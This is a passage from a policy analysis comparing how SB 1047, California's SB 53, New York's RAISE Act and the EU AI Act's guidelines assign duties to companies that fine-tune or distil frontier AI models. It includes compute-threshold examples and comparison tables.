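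The critics were right that no developer can guarantee the result. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* describes testing "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", which is a sensible aim but omits modifications that fall outside that range or that nobody foresaw. The strongest filtering failed once an attacker could supply documents. New methods also keep appearing after release, when a publisher can no longer withdraw the weights. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, in which developers would start taking precautions somewhat below the level of ability they consider dangerous. The spring drafts of SB 1047 had a similar margin in the limited duty exemption, which the Assembly removed in June.

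The final text required only reasonable care, not a guarantee, but it applied that standard to a very wide range of modifications. At 2024 prices, an original developer had to consider fine-tuning that cost up to about $30 million, at least three times the budget of the attacker in OpenAI's study. OpenAI's test is decent evidence that a developer can examine the cheap end of that range. Composer 2 is evidence that near the expensive end, the modifier may be creating new abilities, and only the modifier can observe them as they appear.

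This favours replacing the bill's single number with two, a limit on what the original developer must test and a higher point at which the modifier takes over. One of the spring proposals allowed for this, with a testing limit as low as 2 percent of the original compute and a transfer of responsibility at 25 percent. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, 2 percent is 2.4 × 10^24, or about $2.4 million at 2024 prices, which is within the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed. Between the two limits, the original developer would still be responsible for its decision to publish but would not have to test modifications of that size. Someone could still do serious damage with such a modification, and the studies so far don't show how likely that is.

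## After the veto: how later laws treat modified frontier models

The bill's rules on modified models never took effect. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He thought regulating only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that the state might need its own law, but he wanted it to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

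Newsom's veto message does not mention fine-tuning, derivatives or open-source models, so the summer's amendments on those subjects were not among his stated reasons. His point about small models is still relevant to them. He was right that the bill could miss a dangerous specialised model, because it might be a fine-tuned copy of a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, for which probably nobody had duties. But he overlooked that it might instead be a fine-tuned copy of a covered model, and the bill required the original developer to test for that risk before release.

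### What the governor's working group recommended

At Newsom's request, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models studied what the state should do instead. In June 2025 it published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which includes a chapter on deciding whom a law should cover. Coverage could depend on the company's size, the cost of building the model (including compute), the model's test results, or its effects once people use it. The group advised choosing whichever measure fits the law's purpose.

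Developers can estimate training compute before they start, there are accepted ways to measure it, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to check it. But it predicts risk poorly, partly because it doesn't reflect how widely people use a model. Improvements in training methods also quickly make a compute threshold out of date. The group concluded that lawmakers should not use compute alone, and that it may work best as an easy first filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look.

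SB 1047's test for modifiers used compute and the price of that compute. The working group classed both as measures of cost, so by its reasoning the $10 million floor protected small companies but added little information about danger. The group also noted that distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a larger one's outputs, makes compute harder to count. A modifier who trains on outputs from another company's model benefits from compute that doesn't appear in its own total.

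In a footnote, the group called dealing with derivative models essential to keeping regulation proportionate. It suggested that lawmakers might want different obligations for the first developer and for "an entity downstream that modifies the model", but didn't propose where to draw the line between them.

More than 60 people and organisations commented on a draft of the report. Those who discussed compute thresholds disagreed about whether to keep them, but all acknowledged that thresholds have serious flaws. In its comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI defended thresholds as a way to keep a law narrow but warned that fixed numbers are especially likely to become obsolete.

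### How SB 53 counts later training

Wiener wrote a second bill, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, credits the working group with "sound principles" but still defines a frontier model by compute, as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, whatever the training cost.

Under SB 53, the compute total must include the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" the developer makes to an earlier model. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, it has made a frontier model. SB 53 counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, which probably includes the compute used to produce a model's practice attempts. SB 1047 had left unclear whether that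 compute counted.

The wording is less clear when one company trains a model and another modifies it. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or begun training a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute on it to pass the threshold. The natural reading is that only the person's own compute counts, so a modifier would become a frontier developer only by using more than 10^26 FLOP on someone else's model, over three times SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuning.

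The definition of a frontier model adds the computing power used in the original run to that used in later modifications, without requiring one company to have done both, so it could also be read more broadly, as counting the whole total against the modifier. Under that reading, anyone who fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model, even briefly, would be a frontier developer. The Legislature is very unlikely to have intended this, since it wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

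The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the threshold as cumulative compute from initial training and later modifications. This fairly describes which models the law covers but doesn't establish who their developer is. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) advised companies that "substantially modify" large models to treat the law as a compliance priority. That is sensible advice for a company planning to use nearly 10^26 FLOP, but on the natural reading, almost everyone else who modifies a model can ignore the law.

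SB 53 also keeps a gap from SB 1047. If two unrelated companies exceed 10^26 FLOP only when their training compute is added together, the resulting model may count as a frontier model, but neither company has used enough compute to be its frontier developer.

### What happened to the duties for derivatives

SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning and no category for derivative models. It doesn't require the original developer to test what others could do to its model, take reasonable care to prevent harm from their changes, or withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It also drops SB 1047's requirement that computing clusters identify large customers, which would have been California's main way of finding out who was modifying models.

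Most of the remaining requirements concern disclosure. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a frontier model, on matters such as intended uses and restrictions, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. A large frontier developer, one whose annual revenue including affiliates exceeds $500 million, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments.

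Some of these duties can still apply to modified models. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's own conduct will materially contribute to certain kinds of disaster that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. That conduct includes making a model available for others to modify. A large company that publishes weights should therefore consider foreseeable modifications in its risk assessments, but it largely decides how thoroughly to assess them.

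A frontier developer must also publish a new transparency report when it releases "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law does not define a substantial modification, but large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide what counts as one. Because the text refers to "an existing frontier model" and not the developer's own, the duty may apply to a frontier developer that releases a substantially modified version of a competitor's model. A startup releasing the same version would have no such duty unless it was a frontier developer.

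SB 53's rule on incident reports is in one respect broader than SB 1047's, which covered modified copies only if the developer controlled them. SB 53 requires reports on incidents "pertaining to" the developer's frontier models and does not require the developer to control them. If someone modified a downloaded model and used it in a mass poisoning, the original developer might have to report the incident once it found out, but it would not have to monitor everyone who had downloaded the weights.

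### One modified model under both laws

Suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for $120 million and publishes the weights. A second company, with $200 million in annual revenue, fine-tunes it with 4 × 10^25 FLOP for $40 million, bringing the total compute to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and releases the result.

| Question | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover the modified model? | Yes, as a new covered model | Yes, because its total exceeds 10^26 FLOP |
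| Is the second company a regulated developer? | Yes, it passed both fine-tuning thresholds | Probably not, because it used only 4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| What must the second company do? | Write a protocol, test the model, take reasonable care and undergo audits, among other duties | Probably nothing |
| What must the first company do about modifications before release? | Test for them and take reasonable care | Nothing specific, but a large developer must follow its own framework |

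The second company would need to use more than 2.5 times as much compute to become a frontier developer. Even then it would owe only the basic disclosures, because its revenue is below $500 million. The Attorney General also could not seek SB 53's civil penalties from it, because those penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers.

If the modified model caused a disaster, victims could still sue either company under ordinary negligence law, which SB 53 leaves intact. But SB 53 would not have required either company to test what the $40 million of training had added.

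Newsom thus signed a law that uses the same compute threshold as the bill he had vetoed. Choosing the wrong models does less harm under the new law, because its main consequence for developers is having to publish documents, whereas the vetoed bill could block a release. In its findings, the Legislature also conceded his point that small models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and said they might require further legislation.

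### Updating the definitions

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 leaves any change to its compute threshold to the Legislature. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. According to a September 2025 California State Assembly analysis, this arrangement replaced a provision letting the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer.

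The Department must consult academics, industry, government and the open-source community, and consider similar federal and international thresholds. It must also consider whether people can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria closely match the ones the working group proposed for choosing a threshold.

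The law doesn't specifically call for advice on modifiers. But the rule for counting fine-tuning is part of the definition of a frontier model, so the Department could recommend specifying whose compute counts. It could also propose a separate threshold for modifiers, though only the Legislature could enact one.

### New York's brief attempt to cover distilled models

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began much closer to SB 1047. Lawmakers passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after they agreed to amend it. The version she signed covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them if the new model's compute cost more than $5 million, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explained.

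SB 1047 had no comparable rule. Its fine-tuning test applied to someone who started from a covered model's weights, but with distillation, a company can train a small model on a larger one's outputs without access to the larger model's weights. Under SB 1047, the small model would have been covered only if its own training had passed the thresholds for new models.

The RAISE Act's distillation rule would still have affected few companies. The act's duties applied to "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A startup that spent $6 million distilling a frontier model would have made another frontier model without becoming a large developer. The rule mattered more for large AI companies, which could not have avoided the law by releasing only small models distilled from their big ones.

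New York's bill set no separate threshold for fine-tuners, but an earlier State Senate print, S. 6953-A, required a developer's protocol to explain how its tests assessed whether someone could modify the model or use it to create another frontier model. The wording is very similar to SB 1047's. The print also transferred a developer's responsibilities to anyone who acquired all the intellectual property rights in a model, which would not include someone who downloaded it under a licence.

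Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that replaced the original text. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as closely tracking SB 53 in many respects.

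The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the distillation rule and copies, word for word, SB 53's sentence on counting later training. It is therefore also unclear in New York whose compute counts. On the natural reading, the company that spent $40 million on fine-tuning has no duties there either.

New York added two provisions that matter for modified models. Its law defines "person" to include a group acting in concert, as SB 1047 did, so partners who divided a large training job could count as one developer. SB 53 has no such definition. New York's law also states that nothing in it prevents a large frontier developer from arguing that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. An original developer could use this provision to blame a modifier, but doing so would not give the modifier any duties.

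The law also gives a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could perhaps use that power to clarify how the law treats modifiers. From 2028 it must publish a yearly report, which may recommend changes to the law.

### The European one-third rule

The European Union did adopt a specific threshold for modifiers. Its AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. The European Commission, the EU's executive, addressed this in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on July 18, 2025.

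A modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects this to happen only in "exceptional circumstances". For the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model, one third is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The second company used exactly that much, so it does not become a provider, but it would have with 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

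This rule is similar to the 25 percent clause in SB 1047's June 5 draft, but with a slightly higher percentage. Under both, the modifier needs to know how much compute was used to train the original model. California's draft relied on a disclosure duty for that figure, while the Commission provided a substitute threshold for modifiers who can't find out or estimate it.

The substitute threshold depends on whether the original model counts as having "systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The substitute threshold is one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, for models in this category, and one third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, for other general-purpose models.

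The European rule combines a percentage with a fixed number, while California replaced its percentage with a fixed number. The European fixed number can be much stricter than the percentage. Someone modifying the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model without knowing its training compute would become a provider after using a twelfth of the compute that someone who knew the figure could use. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to estimate the original training compute, and developers who keep it secret make their models riskier to build on.

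Unlike the California committee that abandoned a percentage, the Commission also explained its choice. It preferred a percentage because a fixed number would treat identical modifications differently depending on the size of the model. But under the Commission's approach, someone could use 3 × 10^26 FLOP to modify a model trained with 10^27 without becoming a provider in Europe, while the same training would make them a frontier developer under SB 53.

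The rule differs from SB 1047's final version in several other ways:

| Point | SB 1047, August 2024 | European guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a modifier | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, costing more than $10 million | More than one third of the original compute |
| Original models it applies to | Covered models only | General-purpose models, usually those trained with more than 10^23 FLOP |
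| Original developer heavily fine-tunes its own model | May create a new covered model | Still the same model |
| Modifier's documentation | Protocol for the whole model | Information about the modification only |
| Legal force | Would have been part of the statute | Not binding |

The limit on documentation makes crossing the European threshold less burdensome for most modifiers. They have to describe their changes and new training data, but not how someone else trained the original model. Those who release their version under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from much of the documentation, though they still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data.

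The duties are heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The guidelines presume that the modified model does too, so its new provider must notify the Commission, assess the model's risks and reduce them. The Commission reasoned that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This is a better reason to shift responsibility than the cost of compute alone, and it fits the evidence from Cursor's training of Composer 2.

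The choice of rule also matters for Composer 2. Cursor's share of the training was well past the EU's threshold for modified models, which applies if Cursor put the model on the EU market. The estimated total of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP is too low for SB 53 and would have been too low for SB 1047. If both companies' training counts, however, it exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

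The European threshold is only an indicator of whether a modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the underlying criterion in the guidelines. In principle, a modification that takes little compute but has drastic effects, such as training a model to help with weapons, could meet that criterion. However, the Commission's FAQ treats one third of the compute as the test and tells developers that most fine-tuning will fall below it.

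No known source shows that the June 5 draft influenced the Commission. The guidelines rely on EU product law, under which an important change to a product's performance, purpose or type may make it a new product. A percentage is also an obvious way to measure how much someone has changed a model, so the Commission could easily have reached a similar rule on its own.

### Where the laws stand in December 2026

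| Law | Status | When a modifier takes on duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Probably when its own training exceeds 10^26 FLOP |
| RAISE Act, as first signed | Replaced in March 2026, before taking effect | No separate fine-tuning threshold |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Probably the same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act and guidelines | Model providers' duties began August 2, 2025 | When it uses more than one third of the original compute |

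No enforcement action over a modified model is known under SB 53 or the AI Act, nor is any California guidance on whose compute counts. Under its schedule, the European Commission could enforce providers' duties with fines from August 2, 2026. Providers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively.

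The American laws face opposition from the federal government. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not itself repeal any state law. That would take a successful court challenge or an act of Congress that preempts, or overrides, state laws.

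Congress has at least one text to work from, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), but in June 2026 it was still a discussion draft with no legal force. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. But even full preemption would change little for most people who modify models, because neither state law imposes duties on them unless they train at the scale of a frontier developer.
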